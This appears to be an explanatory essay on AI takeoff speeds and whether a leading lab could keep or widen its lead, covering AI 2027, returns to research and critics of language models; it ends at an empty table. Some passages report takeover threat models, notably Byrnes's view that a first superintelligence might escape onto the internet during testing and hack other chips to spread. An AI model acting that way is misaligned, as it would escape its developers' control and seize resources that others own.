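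### What makes the lag shrink or grow

Self-improvement alone does not lengthen the lag. A rival that reaches the leader's old level, with the same chips and the same methods, speeds up just as the leader did. The lag changes only if the rival takes more or less time than the leader to cover the same ground:

new lag = old lag + (rival's time − leader's time)

If the leader takes 12 months to get from one level to the next, and a rival 3 months behind takes 9 because it knows which ideas failed, they arrive together. If the rival instead takes 18 months because it has fewer chips to run its AI researchers on, the lag grows to 9 months.

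*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, is the best-known case that a lead can survive a gradual takeoff. Kokotajlo accepts Paul Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should matter as much as a 30-year lead did then. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even in Christiano's future.

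The analogy holds only if the whole economy speeds up. A 30-year lead gave a country time to build a fleet, but a lab with a four-month lead can't build much in the physical world unless factories have also become faster.

Kokotajlo used a toy model to argue that a project can pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which many people had told him was necessary. In the model, every project uses all public innovations plus its own secret ones. Suppose that 100 new public innovations appear each month, while the leader finds and hides 5 and the runner-up 4. The leader does only a small part of the world's research, but it always has the most innovations to work with, and after a year it has 12 more than the runner-up.

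A few months later Kokotajlo found that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. In the example the runner-up gains 104 innovations a month, so it needs less than four days to gain the 12 it lacks. If public research speeds up while the stock of secrets grows slowly, the lag shrinks further. He compares the labs to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind the first. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the lead in seconds shrinks.

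This correction greatly weakens the case if most progress is public. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. But he thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably have enough. So the lag depends heavily on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own research.

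Automated research could raise that share. A lab's own models do the work on its chips, and no employee has to take the results elsewhere. Kokotajlo also expected leaks and successful spying to increase much less than the pace of research, because people and their institutions would stay roughly the same. He thinks one AI project leaks far less than a whole economy like Britain's, which failed to keep its early industrial technology at home.

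Rivals might pool their research against a secretive leader. Kokotajlo replied that such coalitions would be hard to form, since AI research relies on scarce researchers talking face to face. That argument is weaker once AI does most of the research, because partners can copy software to each other. He also replied that a successful coalition would be another project, which could gain the decisive advantage itself.

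### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-writers turned these ideas into a detailed story in *AI 2027* (2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research and keeps the best ones for its own use.

The story tracks an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier covers only progress in algorithms, which the scenario treats as about half of all AI progress. If the other half, growth in compute, continues at its usual pace, total progress speeds up by a factor of (1 + multiplier)/2, which is the formula used for the last column of the table. The jump to 10 by mid-2027 comes from a later part of *AI 2027*.

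| Time in the story | Multiplier | Speed-up of total progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Mid-2027 | 10 | 5.5 |

At the mid-2027 pace, the leader makes almost three years of ordinary progress in six months. A company six months behind would once have been a close competitor, but at this pace it trails by almost three years' worth of ordinary progress.

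Yet the scenario is a less clear case of a runaway leader than people often suppose. OpenBrain has AI that beats the best human programmers by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the year, so its takeoff lasts about nine months. Its competitors started three to nine months behind. By Bostrom's comparison, the lead is about as long as the takeoff or somewhat shorter, so some rivals would be partway through their own takeoffs when OpenBrain finished.

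In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its main company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. In February 2027, Chinese spies copy the parameters of OpenBrain's best model in under two hours. This exposes a weakness in Kokotajlo's argument about leaks. Spies may steal secrets no more often than before, but each stolen model now contains more research ability than the last, so a single theft can close most of a gap. The theft doesn't give DeepCent more chips, though, so it still has to get the model running efficiently on worse hardware, and OpenBrain has a better model the next month.

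Reality may be ahead of the scenario in some respects. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from outside estimates of Anthropic's progress that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define such a researcher roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the model itself.

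Other forecasters have moved the same way. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano, whose prediction of a gradual takeoff Kokotajlo had set out to answer, now thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expects it by 2030, because automated research would produce so much progress in a single year. But these forecasts don't cover which lab will lead or how far behind its rivals will be.

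### Returns to research

Growth slows if good ideas become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, studies this using a number called r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Software here means the algorithms that turn a fixed stock of chips into ability.

Let A be the efficiency of the software and K the total research so far. In suitable units, A = K^r. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research a month, so dK/dt = A. Combining the two equations gives

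dA/dt = r · A^(2 − 1/r)

and each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | Ratio between two labs a fixed time apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | Falls towards 1 |
| 1 | The same | Stays constant |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | Grows |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Grows |

If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 55 months when r is 1.2 and about 20 months when r is 2, though real systems would hit physical limits first. The earlier curve, 1/(T − t), corresponds to a very large r, so its exact ratios don't apply here, but the ratio still grows.

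Diminishing returns therefore make it harder for the leader to pull away, even if followers learn nothing from it. With r at 0.5, a rival stays three months behind, but those three months amount to a smaller and smaller gap in capability.

Nobody knows r well. Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 in a 2025 model, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which spans every row of the table. They also assumed that r falls as software nears its limits. They concluded that automating AI research would probably squeeze at least three years of progress into one, but probably not ten. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds some evidence for increasing returns, but argues that the data are weak and the models misspecified.

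Bostrom's older reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are weaker now. He thought a new system might improve quickly by using spare chips and existing written knowledge that earlier systems had not used. *Superintelligence 6* objects that developers seem to have used up both already, and that each would have been a one-time gain anyway. The argument therefore depends on a huge increase in research effort. Thousands of AI researchers could supply that effort, but the remaining ideas might be hard.

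A leader's chance of pulling away also depends on the kind of feedback loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish a loop in which AI improves only software, one in which it also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" loop that also includes building the chips. They expect the software loop to concentrate power in one company or country, because a company could run it inside its own data centres. The full-stack loop needs factories and suppliers in many places, so they expect it to spread the gains more widely.

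### Experiments need chips

The argument for the software loop assumes that more thinking can replace more chips, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If waiting for experiments takes up a quarter of research time and nothing shortens the wait, even infinitely fast researchers can speed up the work only fourfold.

*AI 2027* partly accounts for bottlenecks and diminishing returns. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed in March 2027, but these limits mean its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI.

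*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog of Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, gives the usual reply that smarter researchers get more from each experiment. As evidence, it cites the fact that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms. But labs were also rapidly adding chips in those years, so this doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve with a fixed supply of chips.

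Another difficulty is that some methods work well only at large scale. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss two examples, the transformer and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a large network for each word. A small experiment could have made either look useless. A million automated researchers with tiny budgets might therefore miss the most important ideas and waste time on ones that work only in small models.

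A bottleneck in experiments would slow every lab down, but it wouldn't necessarily bring them closer together. The lab with the most chips could run the most experiments, including large ones that smaller labs don't have the chips to run. A lead in research would then turn into a lead in compute, which AI can also help enlarge. According to the newsletter post *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), OpenAI's models helped design its Jalapeño chip. For selected parts of a language model, AI-written code for the chip ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' versions.

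### Rivals can use the leader's models

AI companies sell access to their models, including to other AI developers. Liberty cites reports that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Anthropic's Claude. If rivals can rent the leader's best model for AI research, the leader's progress speeds up their work as well as its own.

However, the leader gets to use each model first. In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that GPT-6 Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before it was generally available, and that his team had moved some plans forward by about six months. Sottiaux was promoting his own company's model and describing product launches, which are easier to speed up than the discovery of new training methods. A few days later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.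 About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it, using a next-generation model that OpenAI called significantly more capable than Astra, which customers had only just received.

How much the leader gains from having a new model first depends on how long it waits to release it. Suppose the model doubles the speed of research and the leader has it to itself for three months. In that time the leader does six months' worth of ordinary work and its rivals do three. Once the rivals have the model too, they can do the missing three months' worth in a month and a half. A single head start adds only a little to the rivals' lag, but a leader that gets one with every generation of models can add to it each time.

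A leader that wants to pull away may still have to release its best models, because it needs revenue and competitors catch up. Kokotajlo thought in 2019 that a project could live on money from investors or a parent company for about five years, as DeepMind had done while making large losses. That is harder now that training and running models costs so much. Even in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 against a compute bill of $40 billion, so it can't easily stop selling. It releases a cheap model, Agent-1-mini, and later keeps the next model, Agent-2, in-house. A lab can hold back its best model only while its second-best still beats what others sell. Early in the story, several competitors catch up with the model OpenBrain has on the market, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which it had been using to speed up its own research.

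## The view that a new kind of AI is needed and its discoverer leaps ahead

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a simpler, far more efficient algorithm will. If a developer could build superintelligence on a handful of chips, as he roughly expects, it would not need customers to pay for them. A small group could then go from an obscure prototype to superintelligence before the rest of the world notices, a sudden takeoff known in slang as "foom". He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance instead see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

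### What the human brain is supposed to show

Byrnes points out that in 2025 no AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people do this on their own, so he concludes that some algorithm can too. He thinks language models never will, whatever training and software developers add to them.

Byrnes credits most of human intelligence to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of nerve cells, and he regards it as a more or less uniform algorithm that learns from scratch. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, for which evolution had not prepared them. Byrnes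 concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers have yet to find. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and simulations based on them solve only toy problems.

Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but leaves them without a clear way past it. A brain-like AI would learn mainly from its own trials and plans. Deaf children in Nicaragua, for example, created a grammatical language without having one around them to learn from. A language model trained on text without any grammar would not start producing grammar. In early 2026 he added a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box. He doubts they would build up new science there as humanity did, because they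 can't keep working new concepts into their parameters.

The brain proves that general intelligence is possible without reading the whole internet. It is much less certain that the brain's method is simple, or that it is very different from what labs already use. One commenter on the essay cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. The commenter also pointed out that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. But those designs learn from the same text in much the same way, so they may share a limit that a brain-like method would not have.

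### A few chips and a few years of work

Byrnes guesses that about one gaming graphics card could run an AI with human-level ability at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. He expects training to take about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². In practice, he expects researchers to train the AI in a couple of weeks on something like ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. This roughly matches the compute estimate, since ten H100s at full speed do about 10¹⁶ calculations a second and would need 23 days.

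Byrnes's estimate depends on contested opinions about which of the brain's computations matter. But training could be cheap even if his estimate is far too low. Another commenter put a human lifetime of thinking at about 3 × 10²³ calculations, 15 times Byrnes's figure, and estimated that this much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025.

He also expects that once the new method first looks relevant to human-level AI, reaching superintelligence will take very little further research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. He reads *AI 2027* as putting the same stretch at millions of person-years. His main analogy is AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to play as well as a skilled person takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any person takes little more. Developers could also improve a brain-like AI in obvious ways, by adding more artificial neurons,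 speeding it up, or copying it and merging what the copies had learned.

Byrnes estimates that the whole passage would take 0 to 2 years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both thresholds, perhaps within a week. The resulting AI could teach itself whatever it needed, though it would not know everything. He compares it to a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, who could spend a day reading about cryptocurrency and surpass the experts.

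He argues that anyone who expects a slower takeoff has to name a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look it up in some 100,000 neuroscience papers that would make sense once they understood the brain's overall method.

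Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, named one in the comments. He expects the first versions to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times the compute of a human brain, and thinks closing that gap will take a while. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research by running an early version on a large cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human text to get useful results sooner. In that case, the owners of large clusters would have the early lead.

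Greenblatt also doubts that going from human to superhuman is such a small step. He estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill at Go for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, it would take 30 to 300 times as much compute to climb about 5.5 standard deviations, from a skilled player to one far beyond the world champion. He expects AI systems that are matching top humans to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times as much. Unless its algorithm also improved, a group with ten chips would need the equivalent of almost 400,000, which only a few companies have.

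A third commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each useful in itself, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate innovations. If there are 20, researchers might find a few, get a moderately capable AI and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes answers that a partial version may well work, but nobody will be impressed until it does something language models can't. This reply is reasonable, and it implies that as language models improve, a rival method will look useless for longer and its eventual debut will seem more abrupt.

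### What language models suggest about the work involved

Byrnes returned to this dispute in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post. Some people think that researchers who try a new approach to machine learning quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. Others expect a long series of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together make an enormous difference. Byrnes holds the first view, which he associates with Paul Christiano, his opponent on takeoff.

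The history of language models may favour the second school less than it first seems to. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls more than a thousandfold in seven years. Byrnes thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself, account for only about a tenfold reduction since 2018. He attributes up to 3× to mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5× to five smaller changes combined, and perhaps 2× to everything else, which multiply to about 9×.

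Byrnes relies heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much key innovations contributed to efficiency gains. In small models, those innovations accounted for less than 10× of the 22,000× gain that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Byrnes's explanation, based on their work, is that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so a single invention can look like fresh progress every year as models get bigger.

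Much of the remaining improvement comes from better data. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy's small model nanochat, which costs $73 to train, now matches it on one set of tests. Byrnes roughly divides that 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the chips and 8× from better text. A brain-like AI would not depend on carefully chosen text, and its cheap training runs would let researchers test ideas quickly. He therefore expects its developers to get through the remaining work even faster.

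MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates far faster progress, with a yearly gain of 16× to 60× between 2023 and 2025, including gains from training done after the initial training on text. This estimate covers much that Byrnes leaves out of his tenfold figure, so the two don't directly contradict each other. Byrnes's own evidence could also count against his view. If the transformer's value showed up mainly in large models, the next great invention might also look ordinary on ten chips, and only a big lab would learn what it could do. Byrnes calls the comparison weak evidence either way.

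### Why takeoff could be sudden without self-improvement

In terms of Bostrom's formula, people who expect language models to take off quickly usually think the difficulty of improving AI is high and rising, but that AI researchers will add effort even faster. Byrnes argues that low difficulty alone would produce a sudden takeoff. Thirty person-years of work would take a team of 15 two years, or a team of 60 six months, with no help from AI. If the system began to improve itself, it would only shorten the last part of that work.

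In his older account, Eliezer Yudkowsky also expected a small team and a sudden takeoff, but he thought the takeoff would come mainly from self-improvement. He thought human brains and institutions were so inefficient that AI would soon be much better at AI research, and would then redesign itself. Byrnes thinks the decisive jump would come before that redesign, when the AI gained the ability that made it so good at research, because that ability would apply to everything else too.

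The leader's advantage also has a different source. In Byrnes's version, the gap opens because everyone else has been improving the wrong kind of AI, so no advantage has to compound to create it.

Yudkowsky himself no longer insists that an insight is missing. He and Nate Soares write on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that researchers will probably overcome any obstacles. Private investment in AI was more than 20 times as high in 2025 as in 2012, and there were six times as many research teams. This growth is a good reason to expect a solution, but it is also a reason to expect more than one team to find it.

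### Four objections

Byrnes's critics often say that if a much better kind of AI existed, someone would have found it by now. He concedes that valuable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier. But there are exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has its thickest part nearer the hands. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He suggests that the proof might be hard to find but look elegant in hindsight, and that the core of intelligence might be similar.

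In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the proof is machine-verified and settles a question that had been open for 167 years. This partly supports Byrnes, because the prospect of fame and money had not produced an answer in all that time. But the proof runs to 250,000 pages and is "hardly elegant", according to Marcus's *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026). A shorter proof may exist, but the known one doesn't support the hope that hard problems have simple answers.

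The proof matters more for another objection, that AI agents will discover the new method themselves. Byrnes replied in 2025 that language models would help, but only as search engines and programming libraries already do. That comparison now seems to understate what they can contribute. Marcus stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone, but no search engine could have done what Claude did. Byrnes also replies that he mainly cares about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it. But who makes it matters a great deal for whether one lab can stay ahead. If agents find the new method, the lab with the best agents and the most chips to run them on will probably find it first. The discoverer would then be a lab that was already ahead, and Byrnes's view would become a version of the runaway-leader view.

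Language models might also reach superintelligence before any other method gets going. The essay makes no real case against this. Byrnes says he believes they won't, but that he could be wrong, and he encourages others to prepare for it. In early 2026 he said that, if pressed, he would admit he was somewhat surprised by how powerful they had become. He had also stopped predicting that they would "plateau", because chess programs haven't plateaued either and still can't run a company. The timing also weakens his position, since he guessed in 2025 that the new kind of AI was 5 to 25 years away, whereas the *AI 2027* forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

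Byrnes objects when people call the new method "just" another kind of machine learning, because kinds of machine learning can differ enormously in what they get out of the same compute. The transformer and the older LSTM network already follow different scaling curves, and he expects a brain-like algorithm to differ much more. His algorithm might even count as deep learning on the broad reading of the deep learning recipe, but rivals could not learn how to build it from that label.

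### How soon, and who would absorb it

In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post on new paradigms, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models are not enough and asks how long a replacement would take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. If the last big advance came t years ago, the chance that the next one comes within x years is roughly x/(t + x). This formula reproduces his figures and also gives those in the last column, which he doesn't mention.

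| Size of advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasizes the 25% column because many people expect language models to need about the same three to five years. The last column, which is equally part of the estimate, gives a one-in-four chance of waiting decades. The rule also uses no information about AI beyond one date per row. Alexander thinks progress will be faster than the rule predicts, because the number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI will soon add to it.

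His expectations about leads are close to the opposite of Byrnes's. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and frontier labs would not have to repeat that work. In the past, new methods let scaling continue when old ones stopped working. If progress in language models stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while labs look for a replacement, and then progress at the old rate from wherever it stopped. The labs with the most chips would adopt the new method, so no lab would leap ahead.

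This assumes that the new method will need a lot of compute. If ten chips are enough, a lab with a million has no head start in finding it. Alexander also thinks frontier labs won't risk pursuing new methods while scaling still works, which would give an outsider time to find one first.

### A lead that depends on secrecy

If Byrnes's low estimate of the compute needed is right, the discoverer would find it hard to stay ahead. He expects that once people know the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. The discoverer would lack the protection that expensive data centres give frontier labs today, so its lead would last only until somebody else learned the method or discovered it independently.

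Two features of his scenario would help it use that time. It would not need revenue, so it could keep the system to itself, leaving rivals with no product to rent or distill. The secret also would not have to last long. OpenAI's work on what became o1 stayed ahead of DeepSeek for 14 months after the first press report. A lead of that length would cover all of a takeoff lasting weeks and more than half of one lasting two years.

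But Byrnes also says that progress towards the new method depends on researchers who play with small models and publish their papers and code online, so many groups would have most of the pieces before anyone found the last one. If the remaining work takes 30 person-years or less, a second group could find the method soon after the first, as Moonshot and DeepSeek did with reasoning models. A simpler algorithm would let its discoverer move faster, but it would also be easier for others to discover.

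Chips would also matter again after the discovery. If each human-level copy needs its own graphics card, a group with ten H100s could run only a small number of copies, while an established lab that learned the method a month later could run vastly more. Byrnes answers that the first superintelligence would spread beyond its developer's chips. It could hack into others, and each chip it took would help it take more. He thinks the world may already have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

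This is how Byrnes expects a short lead to become a decisive strategic advantage, but the lab might not be the one to gain it. He considers it quite plausible that the system would escape onto the internet while its developers were still testing it. A careful group that was far ahead and had kept its algorithm secret could use its lead for testing, but he thinks that would slow the takeoff by months at best.

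## The view that the recipe falls short and no one pulls far ahead

Byrnes expects whoever finds the missing algorithm to leap ahead. Several better-known critics of language models share his doubts about the present recipe but not that expectation. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun, helped create deep learning. The critics disagree about what is missing, and some have said little about who would benefit from finding it.

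### Learning that generalises

Sutskever, who co-invented AlexNet and later became OpenAI's chief scientist, was for years among the strongest believers in scale. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research. Training text is finite, and he doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything. He expected the current approach to go some distance and "then peter out".

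Sutskever thinks today's models mainly lack generalisation, the ability to apply what they have learned to new situations. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. The second will probably have the better career, and today's models are like the first. This could explain why a model that excels on hard tests may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

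Evolution may have prepared people to see and move, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming. People learn those quickly too, so Sutskever infers, much as Byrnes does, that they have a better learning method. He has ideas about what that method is but would not describe them, because companies no longer discuss such things freely. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

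He thinks several such systems will probably appear at roughly the same time. When one company releases the first, its rivals won't know how it works, but they will know that something different is possible and start looking for it. Competition will then push companies to specialise. If one company has used a great deal of compute and built up the experience to become superb at litigation, for example, rivals will be reluctant to compete with it in that field.

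Patel objected that the first company to build a human-like learner could put a copy into every job and combine what the copies learned. Sutskever called this a valid argument but answered only with a "strong intuition" that events would go another way. That leaves a serious gap in his case, because rivals who rediscover the learning algorithm would still lack what a million copies had learned from customers. Specialisation protects followers only if they start before the leader has filled most of the niches.

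Sutskever also predicted that the labs' strategies would converge, but he was talking mainly about how to make AI safe. When Patel asked about technical methods, Sutskever said these would "probably" converge eventually as well.

### Models of the physical world

LeCun thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying in 2025 that reaching human level merely by scaling them up was "just not going to happen". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he calls them a dead end only as a route to superintelligence. He made the same case in July 2026, telling a Paris conference that a child learns more from watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

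LeCun often supports that claim with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second. The total is about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. But successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and children born blind become intelligent without any of this data, which weakens the comparison.

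He wants to replace next-word prediction with a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop. His design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers that summarises it, and does the same for a hidden part, y. A predictor P then tries to get from one summary to the other. In simplified form, training reduces the distance between the guess and the target:

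loss = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖

Because the network predicts summaries rather than pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. But an encoder that gave every video the same summary would have zero loss despite having learned nothing, so designers have to add safeguards against this.

LeCun says a model can be used for planning if it predicts the state of the world after an action (Brown University, 2026). For this, the predictor also takes a possible action as input. The program tries out many sequences of actions inside the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

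The best-known test is V-JEPA 2, which Meta published in June 2025, while LeCun was still there. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the model is still far from a general planner. In an interview with Manyika, LeCun admits that learning by prediction has proved much harder with video than with text. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes May 2026 research from his circle as supporting JEPA's aim but finding current models brittle.

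LeCun expects the new method to spread through open research. He argues that no company has a monopoly on good ideas and that research moves faster when people share it. He expects a few open-source AI platforms to dominate, as the free operating system Linux dominates computing infrastructure. His own company, AMI Labs, may not bear this out. It promised to publish its findings and release much of its code, a promise that VKTR predicted "will be tested". By September 2026 it had become a leading example of secrecy among world-model developers, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. If the new method spreads only through publication, a lab that discovers it could keep it to itself by not publishing.

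### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, object to relying on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system that learns by imitating people can't get far past what people already know. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and one trained on texts from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To go further, they say, a system has to test its ideas against the world.

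Silver and Sutton want agents that live through one long stream of experience instead of separate short conversations. The agents' reward would come from measured consequences, such as exam results or a user's heart rate, instead of human ratings. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

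Sutton is the harsher critic of language models. He told Patel in September 2025 that they have no real goals and get no feedback from the world on whether they are right, so they are a poor starting point. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

His group has also found that networks can gradually lose the ability to learn, which is an obstacle to lifelong learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no intermediate layers achieves. The researchers largely prevented this decline by continually resetting a small number of the least useful units while training the rest as usual.

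Neither has made a detailed case that leads will fade, so they belong to this position more loosely than Sutskever does. But Sutton did warn Patel that an AI that absorbed what its copies had learned could be corrupted, because the outside knowledge might change its goals or even take it over. If merging is that risky, a leader will find it harder to turn a million copies into one superior mind. On the other hand, a system that learns from experience learns most when many people use it, which favours companies that already have customers.

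### Rules and symbols

Gary Marcus thinks neural networks lack explicit rules that apply to any input. Someone who learns that if Ann is Bob's sibling, then Bob is Ann's, can apply the rule to two people they have never heard of. Marcus argues that a network approximates such rules from examples and becomes unreliable when a case differs too much from those examples. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) proposes hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, large stores of knowledge and explicit models of the situation at hand. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) works partly this way. A language model suggests a line or point to add to a diagram, and a rule-based program deduces what follows.

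In early 2024 Marcus correctly predicted that seven to ten companies would have models at GPT-4's level, that there would be price wars, and that no company would have much lasting advantage. Those forecasts were about language models, so they aren't evidence of what would happen with a successor to them. His best reason for expecting a successor to spread too is that symbolic methods have been public for decades. He has also called for an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and designed to share its results.

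### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't think superintelligence depends on finding one particular algorithm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing methods, building products and adopting them, and expect the later steps to take decades. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In medicine and other risky fields, AI will also have to learn from trials in real use, which nobody can safely run at computer speed.

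They also doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power, since people gain power through tools and institutions, which will include AI. On this view, a six-month lead gives a lab very little advantage, because its methods soon reach others and the benefits go to whoever uses those methods well.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their position more conditional. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came soon. They disagree about how likely it is to come soon. Slow adoption also does less to hold back a leading lab whose AI mainly speeds up its own research, since the lab doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to use it.

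### The companies

Investors have put over $9 billion into companies that these critics lead or work for.

| Company | People | Started | What it is betting on | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
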